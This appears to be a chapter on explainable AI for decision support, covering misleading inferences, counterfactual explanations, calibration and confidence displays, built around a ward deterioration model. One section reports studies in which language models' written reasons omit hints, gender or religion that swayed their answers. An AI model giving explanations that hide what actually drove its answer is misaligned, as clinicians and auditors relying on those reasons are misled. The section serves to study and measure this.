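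### What people wrongly infer

An accurate explanation can still lead people to false conclusions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for a model that diagnoses disease. For each type, participants judged one statement that could be settled from the explanation and one that could not, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". They judged the first kind correctly 68% of the time with global feature importance, 85% with a chart of the decision boundary, and 50% with a description of the model's structure. They seldom recognized the second kind, and were right only 39% of the time even with counterfactuals, the best type on this measure. With feature importance, people who got the second kind wrong were more confident than people who got it right. Each type was tested with only one statement of each kind, so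 the ranking of types is less certain than the general pattern.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, investigated where the false conclusions come from. They interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants correctly understood what the explanations showed. When a question went beyond that, they rarely noticed and assumed something about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine assumed that an input's contribution showed what would happen if the input changed.

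That assumption can be dangerous. In a model that treats both very slow and very fast breathing as signs of trouble, a breathing rate of 6 adds to the risk, and a reader may conclude that a lower rate would be safer when it would actually raise the risk. People also assume that the explanation for one case applies to others. Lactate contributes most for the ward patient, but for someone with a lactate of 1.2 and a breathing rate of 30, breathing contributes 2.1 and lactate only 0.16.

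Showing more explanations did not reliably correct these errors. When the interviewees saw all three explanations together, they tended to pick a favorite and use it to answer every question. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question, says why, and then shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognized as unanswerable. The response curves, a form of what-if explanation, show how the output changes as one input varies.

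| Help received | Feature attribution | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

Accuracy on answerable questions about feature attributions also rose, from 68% to 80% with the full chatbot, so people did not simply learn to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from extra study, because the chatbot groups took about six minutes longer and no group used a chatbot without the corrections. The test followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson lasts. A hospital without a chatbot can at least print the limits beside the chart: "These scores are for this patient only. They do not show what would happen if a reading changed."

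### One case or the whole model

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, examined whether people decide better with an explanation of one case or with a more general description of the model, and whether the model's confidence matters. They reanalyzed two experiments with 242 people in total, one on loan applications and one on job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, together with either a feature attribution or what the paper calls a model-centric explanation. When the AI was right, the paper's fitted coefficients imply these rates of correct human decisions:

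| Explanation | AI confidence low | AI confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | 49% | 73% |
| Feature attribution | 59% | 81% |

Feature attributions helped at both confidence levels, but the difference between low and high confidence was more than twice as large as the effect of the attributions. The displayed confidence score may not account for all of that difference, because cases with high model confidence are probably easier for people too.

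In the loan experiment, the "model-centric" group saw anchor rules, which explain one case rather than the whole model, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two scopes. The result is therefore stronger evidence for attributions over the particular alternatives in these experiments than for why explanations over how explanations.

When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and increased it among those who scored high. The paper's suggested explanation is that the more analytical people convinced themselves that the AI's reasons were sound. This finding rests on 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). The paper's text reports over-reliance between 11% and 28%, while its regression table implies rates between 62% and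 81%. The effect has the same direction in both, but the finding is still too uncertain to base a screen design on.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model that advises a clinician can write its own why explanation, and the result usually reads well. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness by changing one fact in a question at a time, recording how far the answers shift, and checking whether the facts with the largest effects are also the ones the model's explanations mention most.

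Their opening example shows how a plausible explanation can fail. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character in its explanations. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

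Two tests on medical exam questions found that removing a reason a model had given often did not change its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 questions to six models, mostly small or older ones, and deleted each clinical concept a model had cited. Only 23% of the deletions changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro by blacking out the part of the question behind each reasoning step. Across 100 questions, about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

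A removal test misses a reason when the remaining ones are enough to produce the same answer, so these figures do not show that 77% or 90% of the reasons were false. For example, if a ward patient aged 70 has a lactate of 6.0 and a breathing rate of 40, setting either reading back to normal leaves the alarm on. The test would count both as irrelevant, although together they add 7.6 to the log-odds. The same effect may explain why Bolla and colleagues found that fewer deletions mattered when the model's answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect shortcuts, but a clear-cut question with several clues supporting the same answer would give the same result. The test can also count irrelevant reasons as relevant. The least consistent model gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when the question stayed the same, so some of the changes after a deletion may have been due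 to chance.

Adding an influence gives clearer evidence than removing one. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The three models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A clinician reading those explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. A colleague's mistaken note in the patient's record could have a similar effect.

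Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge such an influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint had swayed the answer, the best model acknowledged it in its working 90% of the time, and the worst did so 40% of the time. Whether a model mentions a hint is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a model may mention one only while checking an answer it reached some other way.

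Explanations can also omit influences when no hint has been planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used software to propose factors that might affect decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions, and then to add or remove each one. For Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence showing that a loan applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When that sentence reversed a decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12% of the time. Someone reading one explanation could not detect an effect of this size, but it could matter a great deal to a bank with 100,000 applicants.

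The best evidence for written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on cases that included heart disease, breast cancer and income. Other language models acted as observers, predicting each model's answer to a slightly different case with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, so they apparently contain some information that another model could not supply. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and people might gain less from explanations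 than these observers did.

The measurements are still in dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are poorly suited to written explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and reasons each time it runs. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Newer models have since overtaken those in these experiments, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a product that a hospital buys now. The hospital should ask the vendor for tests on the current version.

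Until such tests exist, a clinician can use a language model's reasons as claims about the patient. If the model writes that lactate is rising, she can check the results and judge whether a rise supports the advice. She can't conclude that lactate determined the answer, or that a factor the text omits had no influence. For an audit, someone has to change the inputs and see how the output responds. When a conventional model makes the prediction, it is safer to have the language model interpret the user's question and word the reply while ordinary software calculates the explanation from the predictive model, as Xuan and colleagues did in their chatbot.

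## What-if explanations

What-if and how-to explanations both run the model on altered facts, but they work in opposite directions. A what-if explanation starts from a changed input. If the nurse sets lactate to 2.0 instead of 3.0, the log-odds become −4 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −1.4, and the risk falls to about 20%. A how-to explanation starts from the output the user wants, which in this case is no alarm. The alarm threshold of 30% corresponds to log-odds of −0.85, so this patient's log-odds would have to fall by 0.25. Each unit of lactate adds 0.8, so that would require lactate to fall by 0.31, to about 2.69.

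Either kind can also show how stable a recommendation is, besides helping a planner find alternatives or a loan applicant find what to change. If the laboratory's lactate reading could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the risk would lie between 32% and 39%, and the alarm would sound regardless. If the error could be 0.4, the risk would lie between 28% and 43%, and the nurse would have a reason to repeat the test.

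A designer can offer what-if explanations for any model that the software can rerun. How-to explanations also need a search method, and the designer has to decide what counts as a small change.

### Searching for the smallest change

The search looks for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the actual case x, on the condition that the model gives the desired output for x′. An influential early paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), turns both requirements into one quantity to minimize:

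λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, d is the distance between the original and altered cases, and λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output. The software finds the best x′, raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats this from several random starting points because a search can get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

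The distance is hard to define because, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, inputs usually have scales that do not translate into one another. On the ward, a fall of 0.31 in lactate, 1.65 in breathing rate or 8.24 in age would each bring the risk down to 30%. The fall in lactate is the smallest number, but if the laboratory reported lactate in milligrams per deciliter, it would be about 2.8, and the fall in breathing rate would be the smallest.

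The 2017 paper's remedy is to divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (the distance from the median within which half of the cases lie) and add up the results. Suppose the median absolute deviations for the ward's patients are 4 breaths, 0.6 units of lactate and 12 years.

| Single change that brings the risk to 30% | Size of change | Median absolute deviation | Scaled distance |
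|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 1.65 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Lactate | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Age | 8.24 | 12 | 0.69 |

The search would now choose breathing rate. On a ward where lactate varied more, with a deviation of 1.0, it would choose lactate.

Adding up the changes in this way also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read. If the software squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest case would have a lactate of 2.9, a breathing rate of 25.2 and an age of 68.5, which few nurses could use. *GeCo* (2021), a system designed to produce counterfactuals in real time, includes the number of changed inputs in its distance.

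The altered case should also be one that could occur. The 2017 paper tested its search on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, it produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Better scaling fixed the grade averages. Links between inputs need separate rules. *RealAC* (2025) gives the example of advice that ignores such a link by telling someone to take more steps without walking any farther.

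The explanation should also be actionable, meaning that it names only changes the person can make. The ward's alarm would stop if the patient were 61, but nobody can change the patient's age. If every relevant condition is fixed, a how-to explanation is of little use. In one such scene in *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compared explanations for smart homes and similar settings, the counterfactual differed from an ordinary causal explanation only in its wording.

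An auditor should lift this constraint. In the law-school example, the search changed Black students' race to white to raise their predicted grades, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A search that could not change race would have hidden this. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race had no influence.

Even a plausible and actionable change may not be the one people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that 20 online workers in a pilot preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. One applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt and another to earn more, so it makes sense to show several options.

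The explanation can also stop being valid before anyone acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) observes that a loan applicant may expect a counterfactual to remain valid as her other circumstances change, and that this expectation can be wrong for a complex model. The same problem occurs even in the simple ward model. With a lactate of 2.6 the risk is 28%, but one extra breath per minute raises it to 32% and the alarm sounds again.

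### A changed number is not a treatment

The most dangerous mistake is to read a what-if explanation as a forecast of what treatment would do. The model learned associations from past patients. For a lactate of 2.0, it estimates

P(deterioration | lactate = 2.0, other readings unchanged),

which is the risk among patients who happen to have those readings. A doctor considering treatment needs

P(deterioration | do(lactate = 2.0)),

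where "do" means that someone intervenes to make this patient's lactate 2.0. The two can differ widely. Because lactate is only a sign of oxygen shortage, a drug that removed it from the blood without improving the oxygen supply would cut the displayed risk from 35% to 20% and leave the patient just as ill. A treatment that restored the oxygen supply might lower breathing rate as well as lactate and help more than the lactate figure suggests.

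Past treatment can also distort what-if explanations. If doctors used to send patients with very high lactate straight to intensive care, fewer of those patients may have deteriorated. A more flexible model than the ward's could then predict lower risk as lactate rises.

People readily make this mistake. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, from having an advanced degree to owning an office plant. One group saw only the factors, and a second also saw an AI's prediction that the friend earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant.

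The third group was more willing than either of the others to recommend acting on the factors. But its ratings of how well the factors predicted salary were not significantly higher than the second group's, so the counterfactuals apparently changed people's beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, with 271 people, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. A hospital could print a similar warning beside the control: "This shows how the score would change, not how the patient would respond to treatment."

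Medical training may not stop users from mistaking a change in the model's output for the effect of a treatment. One expert in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) described changing the drugs and doses for a patient with hypertension to see how they would affect the patient's blood pressure. That use is sound only if the model estimates treatment effects, which requires data from trials or careful adjustment for the reasons past patients received each treatment. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) likewise recommends causal models to make counterfactual explanations actionable.

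### Sliders, ranges and ready-made scenarios

A slider lets the nurse test any value, but she has to choose an input and a value, remember the previous output and judge whether the difference matters. Three inputs with ten settings each give 1,000 combinations. A sensitivity range removes the need for these trials by showing the result, for example "The alarm stays on at any lactate of 2.7 or more." It is quick to read, but it covers one input at a time.

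Ready-made scenarios ask even less of her, because she only has to read them. The designer has to guess which ones she will need.

| Scenario | Log-odds | Risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate falls to 2.0 | −1.4 | 20% | No |
| Breathing rate falls to 20 | −1.5 | 18% | No |
| Both fall | −2.3 | 9% | No |
| Lactate rises to 4.0 | +0.2 | 55% | Yes |

The third scenario changes two readings together, which a slider for one input cannot do. This matters when inputs are linked, as blood pressure and heart rate often are.

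Users may not discover that a control is interactive. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) showed 11 healthcare professionals a mock-up of a dashboard that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. The professionals were asked whether the system could show what would happen if a patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5. It could, but six of the 11 did not answer correctly. The next version marked the interactive charts with icons and added what-if controls to the chart of risk factors.

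In an online test of that version, all 45 healthcare professionals and 88% of the 51 patients with diabetes suggested suitable actions for reducing a patient's risk, although 31% of the professionals did not justify their suggestions sufficiently. The test had no control group, so we don't know how much the what-if controls contributed. Participants could also draw on what they already knew about diabetes, and most of those in the first test did. One of them said the controls would let patients see how lower blood sugar improves their health. Lower blood sugar may well improve their health, but a model fitted to health records is not evidence that it does.

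A language model can make counterfactuals easier to use by turning them into advice. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya and Vanherwegen, 2025) describes a chat agent that does this for people at high risk of cardiovascular disease. Those who had used conversational AI before benefited more from the explanations than novices did, so a chat interface isn't necessarily easier for everyone.

Ranges may work better than single values in how-to explanations too. "No alarm as long as lactate is at most 2.4 and breathing rate at most 27" still holds after the extra breath that invalidated the earlier explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated house prices after seeing an AI's prediction. People who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation, while people who saw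 single-value counterfactuals or feature importance did not.

The paper's data do not establish its claim that ranges are superior. The effect of single values narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), and the three types did not differ significantly from one another. None of them helped people predict the AI's output for new houses. When participants later had to choose between the AI's estimate and their own, the group that had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than the control group did. That was generally wise here because the AI's errors tended to be smaller, but it does not show that ranges help people recognize a bad prediction.

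### Whether counterfactuals improve decisions

Cau and Spano, who also ran the experiments on explanation scope, tested counterfactuals on loan decisions in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025). They assigned 288 online participants, most with little lending experience, to six groups. One group had no AI help, one had AI advice alone, and the other four had advice with one type of explanation each: similar examples, feature attributions, anchor rules or counterfactuals. The counterfactual group saw three altered versions of each application, with the changed values highlighted. Everyone practiced on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. The screen gave the AI's accuracy as 83%, but the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on only five of the final eight.

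Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the feature attributions, but they made somewhat better decisions with counterfactuals than people without AI help did. The estimated gain was 0.39 in log-odds, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%. According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals enhanced accuracy, but the result (p = 0.015) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01, which was adjusted for the number of tests. Direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences.

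The gain seems to come almost entirely from cases in which the AI was wrong. A follow-up analysis implies that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 in those cases and by only 0.03 when the AI was right. This pattern would be valuable, since people most need help when the advice is bad. Perhaps the altered applications made people look more closely at the facts. But the analysis was exploratory, and all participants judged the same three cases of wrong advice, so another set of loans could give a different result.

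The loan study does not really conflict with Haag's average of about zero for counterfactuals. Haag's average compares them with AI advice alone, and Cau and Spano also found no significant gain in that comparison. Their 0.39 comes from a comparison with people who had no AI help. Haag's average also includes anchor rules, which the loan study tested separately. The AI in the loan study was often wrong, which may have given the explanations more chance to help than usual, but Haag could not test this because too few experiments reported the necessary data. Overall, the two sources give more support for using counterfactuals to explore a decision or find what would change it than for using them to make advice more accurate.

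Older experiments also had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes one in which what-if, how-to, why-not and why explanations all improved performance over no explanation, and another in which counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge of the subject. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), counterfactuals made people more accurate, but the benefit did not grow between the training and testing phases. The counterfactuals apparently helped people with the case being explained without teaching them much about later ones.

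Recent work with experts measures usability more than effects on decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interactive tool with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The clinicians gave it an average usability score of 64 out of 100, and senior clinicians rated it higher than junior ones (67 against 60). These scores don't show whether a hospital's nurses would catch more false alarms by moving a slider.

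## Confidence explanations

A confidence explanation helps a user decide how much weight to give a piece of advice and where to focus. A nurse with two alarms, one at 35% and one at 80%, has a reason to see the second patient first. A planner who knows that only Tuesday's forecast is uncertain can check just that day's roster. But the user has to know what the number refers to, and a percentage beside a recommendation can refer to at least three different things.

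### What the number refers to

The ward model's 35% is the probability that the patient deteriorates within 24 hours, which can be very different from the probability that the recommendation is right. The alarm means that the risk is above 30%. If 700 of 2,000 past patients with similar readings deteriorated, the ward can be more than 99% sure that the risk for such patients is above 30%, and so that the alarm should be on, even though the patient is only 35% likely to deteriorate.

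The number can also describe uncertainty about the model, meaning how far off the 35% estimate might be. If 700 of 2,000 patients deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 37%, but if 7 of 20 did, it runs from about 18% to 57%.

A nurse who can't tell whether a confidence figure refers to the event or the recommendation may respond too little or too much. If the screen reads "Alarm on. Confidence 35%", where 35% is the risk of deterioration, she may conclude that the alarm is probably a mistake and silence it. If she did this for 100 such patients, she would ignore about 35 who went on to deteriorate. For a patient with a 10% risk, the screen might read "No alarm. Confidence 90%", where 90% is the chance that the patient stays stable. A nurse who has learned to read the number as a risk would call the doctor unnecessarily. Naming the event ("35% risk of deterioration within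 24 hours") prevents both mistakes.

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove. The 18–57% interval is epistemic, so data from more patients would narrow it. Those data still would not show which 35 of 100 people with identical readings will deteriorate, because that uncertainty is aleatoric. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, add a third source of uncertainty, noisy inputs, such as laboratory error in the lactate reading.

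### Calibration and how to measure it

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, is expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the outputs into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

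Suppose a model gives 100 outputs, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 60%.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72% | | 0.06 |

The error is 0.06, all of it from overconfidence in the first group. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

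The measured error depends on how the outputs are grouped. If the 60% outputs were right 75% of the time, that group would be underconfident, the other would be overconfident, and the error would be 0.12. An analyst who put all 100 outputs in one group would then find an average confidence of 78%, with 78% of outputs right, and so no error.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean the figures are useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but gives right and wrong answers the same score. In the example, that model would report 72% every time, so nobody could use the score to tell which outputs to check.

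The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The original outputs score 0.198 and the constant 72% scores 0.202. Changing only the overconfident 90% to 80% in the original outputs gives 0.192.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities to fit the results of past cases not used in its training. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods. Binning replaces every output in a group with the share of that group that turned out true, so the 90% in the example becomes 80%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, so it can correct more kinds of distortion but is more likely to fit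 noise.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Dividing by 2 moves the ward patient's log-odds from −0.6 to −0.3 and the risk from 35.4% to 42.6%. A patient at 25% would move to 37% and set off the alarm, so a team that recalibrates a model also has to review the alarm threshold.

These methods can greatly reduce calibration error. Nizri and colleagues trained one neural network to predict rain and another to predict loan repayment. Isotonic regression cut the error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and accuracy hardly changed. But the correction can fail if later cases differ from those used to fit it.

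### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every answer that cannot reasonably be excluded based on the model's output, and conformal prediction gives such sets a coverage guarantee. To get 90% coverage on the ward, an analyst could take 99 past patients who were not in the model's training data. For each one, she notes the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. She sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If it is 0.70, the software lists, for each new patient, every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

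The patient in the running example has a 65% chance of staying stable and a 35% chance of deteriorating, so the set contains both outcomes and the prediction is inconclusive. For a patient with a 10% risk, the set contains only "stable". If new patients resemble the 99, the sets will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average.

The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each kind of patient. If one patient in ten deteriorates, sets that contain only "stable" for everyone reach 90% coverage but miss every patient who deteriorates. The analyst can fix this by computing a separate cutoff for each outcome. When there are only two outcomes, a set adds little to the probability. Sets are more useful for a diagnosis with many candidates, where a doctor can use a set such as "pneumonia or heart failure" to decide what to test for.

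### Ways to show uncertainty

| Form | Example on the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Risk of deterioration in 24 hours: 35%" | Suggests more precision than the data may support |
| Frequency | "About 35 in 100 patients with these readings deteriorate" | Takes longer to read |
| Range | "Risk between 18% and 57%" | May leave the nurse unsure what to do |
| Words | "Moderate risk" | Means different things to different people |
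| Declining to advise | "No estimate: patient is on a ventilator" | Gives no help, often in the hardest cases |

A number or a frequency is a reasonable first choice for showing how likely the event is, with a range added when it is wide enough to change what the nurse would do. Wang and colleagues cite research in which quantile dot plots, which draw a forecast as a set of equally likely dots, helped people judge probabilities. Their own experiments tested a more elaborate display that showed the uncertainty in each bar of a feature attribution. This display helped people understand the system, but they took longer and their decisions did not improve.

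Expressing confidence in words is risky because the cutoffs vary. In the stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, "high" confidence meant 75% to 90%, while a breast cancer experiment described below counted anything under 90% as "low". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but did not make people's decisions more accurate. The hedges apparently made people less likely to accept correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

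A system usually needs a rule added outside the model to make it withhold advice. The ward model will calculate a risk for a patient on a ventilator just as it does for anyone else. Language models have a similar limitation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model trained to continue text does not by default decline to continue.

### What a good figure can hide

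A model calculates its confidence from the same inputs as its prediction, so the figure can't reflect anything those inputs leave out. The ward model has no input for confusion, which can be an early sign of serious illness. Its 35% may be accurate across all patients with these three readings but much too low for those who have just become confused. A confidence explanation therefore works better alongside a why explanation, which shows the nurse which inputs the model used and lets her notice what is missing.

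Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in one group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 35% risk of deteriorating, and 350 of them do. The estimate matches the overall rate, but 200 of these patients have weakened immune systems, and 110 of those (55%) deteriorate, compared with 240 (30%) of the other 800. The stated risk is therefore 20 percentage points too low for the higher-risk group. An analyst can find this error only by checking calibration separately for each group, which is difficult when groups are small. For example, 20 patients are too few to tell a 35% risk from a 55% risk.

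### Whether people decide better with it

People respond to confidence scores, but their decisions don't always improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which the scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones but did not change the quality of their decisions. The participants also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI, so knowing when to doubt it did not help them find a better answer. A nurse who doubts a recommendation can get more information by examining the patient.

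The best result for confidence comes from Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*. They asked 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes to choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, 20 times. Each person first chose alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally saw one of six forms of support, with 18 people per form:

- a written explanation
- a labeled picture of the food
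- confidence levels for the AI and the user
- a request to enter their own confidence and their guess at the AI's
- questions from the AI to prompt reflection
- a chart of the AI's and the user's past performance

Participants needed help judging the suggestions. They chose correctly in 42% of cases before seeing a wrong suggestion and in 26% afterwards. Right suggestions raised the rate from 71% to 80%.

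The group that saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), which is fairly strong evidence even though it is one of six tests, one for each group. One of the two explanation groups also improved (p = 0.018), but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was the written or the visual one. The other groups did not improve significantly, including the one with the performance chart (p = 0.092), although the abstract lists that chart among the successes.

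The AI's confidence may not have caused the gain, because the same screen also showed an estimate of the user's own chance of being right. The language model that produced this estimate had received the correct answer, so a low figure could have warned people that they were about to choose wrongly. A real system would not have the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well a confidence display would work in practice.

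Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, on ultrasound images of breast tissue. The clinicians diagnosed 10 images alone and then 10 at each of four levels of AI support. The first level gave the AI's suggestion, the second added probabilities for the three possible diagnoses, the third also marked the suspected tumor's location, and the fourth separated the marked areas into high and low confidence. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

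The researchers compared images for which the AI's top probability was at least 90% (high confidence) or below 90% (low confidence) with images shown without any probability. Low confidence reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians took about 50% longer to decide. They seem to have become more careful when the AI's confidence was low, as a designer would want. High confidence had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.169), although the researchers write in the abstract that it increased trust substantially. All participants went through the levels in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the differences.

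The paper also concludes that high confidence led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, but its results table probably contains an error. The table lists a 1.5-point drop under high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and an 8.7-point drop under low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). Those p-values would make the first estimate about 30 times as precise as the second, whereas the high- and low-confidence estimates for trust, agreement and time are almost equally precise. Swapping the two p-values removes the discrepancy. Accuracy would then have fallen significantly when the AI was unsure, perhaps because those images were harder, and the evidence for over-reliance would disappear.

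Cau and colleagues examined whether an explanation should depend on the AI's confidence. Their 184 participants, none of them experienced traders, decided whether to buy or sell stocks with the help of an AI that predicted the price a week ahead. The explanations followed three styles of reasoning: inductive (similar past cases), abductive (a feature attribution) and deductive (a rule). The paper reports four of the eight rates of correct decisions below, and the other four follow from its regression.

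| Explanation | AI confidence low | AI confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | about 37% |
| Inductive | about 48% | 43.0% |
| Abductive | about 38% | 52.5% |
| Deductive | about 41% | 50.5% |

The paper recommends showing explanations when confidence is high and omitting them when it is low. However, the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right exactly half the time at both confidence levels. When the AI displayed 75% to 90% confidence, it was therefore right only 50% of the time, and the best rates in the table are close to chance. The rule might work with a calibrated model, but this experiment can't establish that.

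Participants in the experiment ranked the stock charts as the most helpful information when the AI's confidence was low, but ranked the charts and the AI's prediction about equally when it was high. This suggests that a confidence figure can direct people's attention to the evidence, even if novices then don't know how to interpret it.

Better calibration alone may not change behavior. Nizri and colleagues showed rain forecasts to 150 people and loan predictions to 175. Recalibrating the probabilities did not increase people's trust in the model or make their decisions follow its predictions more closely. Decisions did follow the predictions more closely when the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the screen shows 90% when the true probability is 80%.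 This would be risky in a hospital, because staff who learned to take the numbers at face value would then be overconfident. Calibration is still worth having, since an uncalibrated figure misleads anyone who does use it.

### Effects on the user's own confidence

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was 80% accurate with an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants were about 64% accurate without its help.

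Participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's and stayed closer to it when they later worked without it. Their accuracy did not change, so this worsened calibration for most of them. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its level took their confidence further from their accuracy. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants also tended to be more confident (a weak correlation of 0.17), but afterwards this correlation was no longer detectable. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right reduced the shift in confidence.

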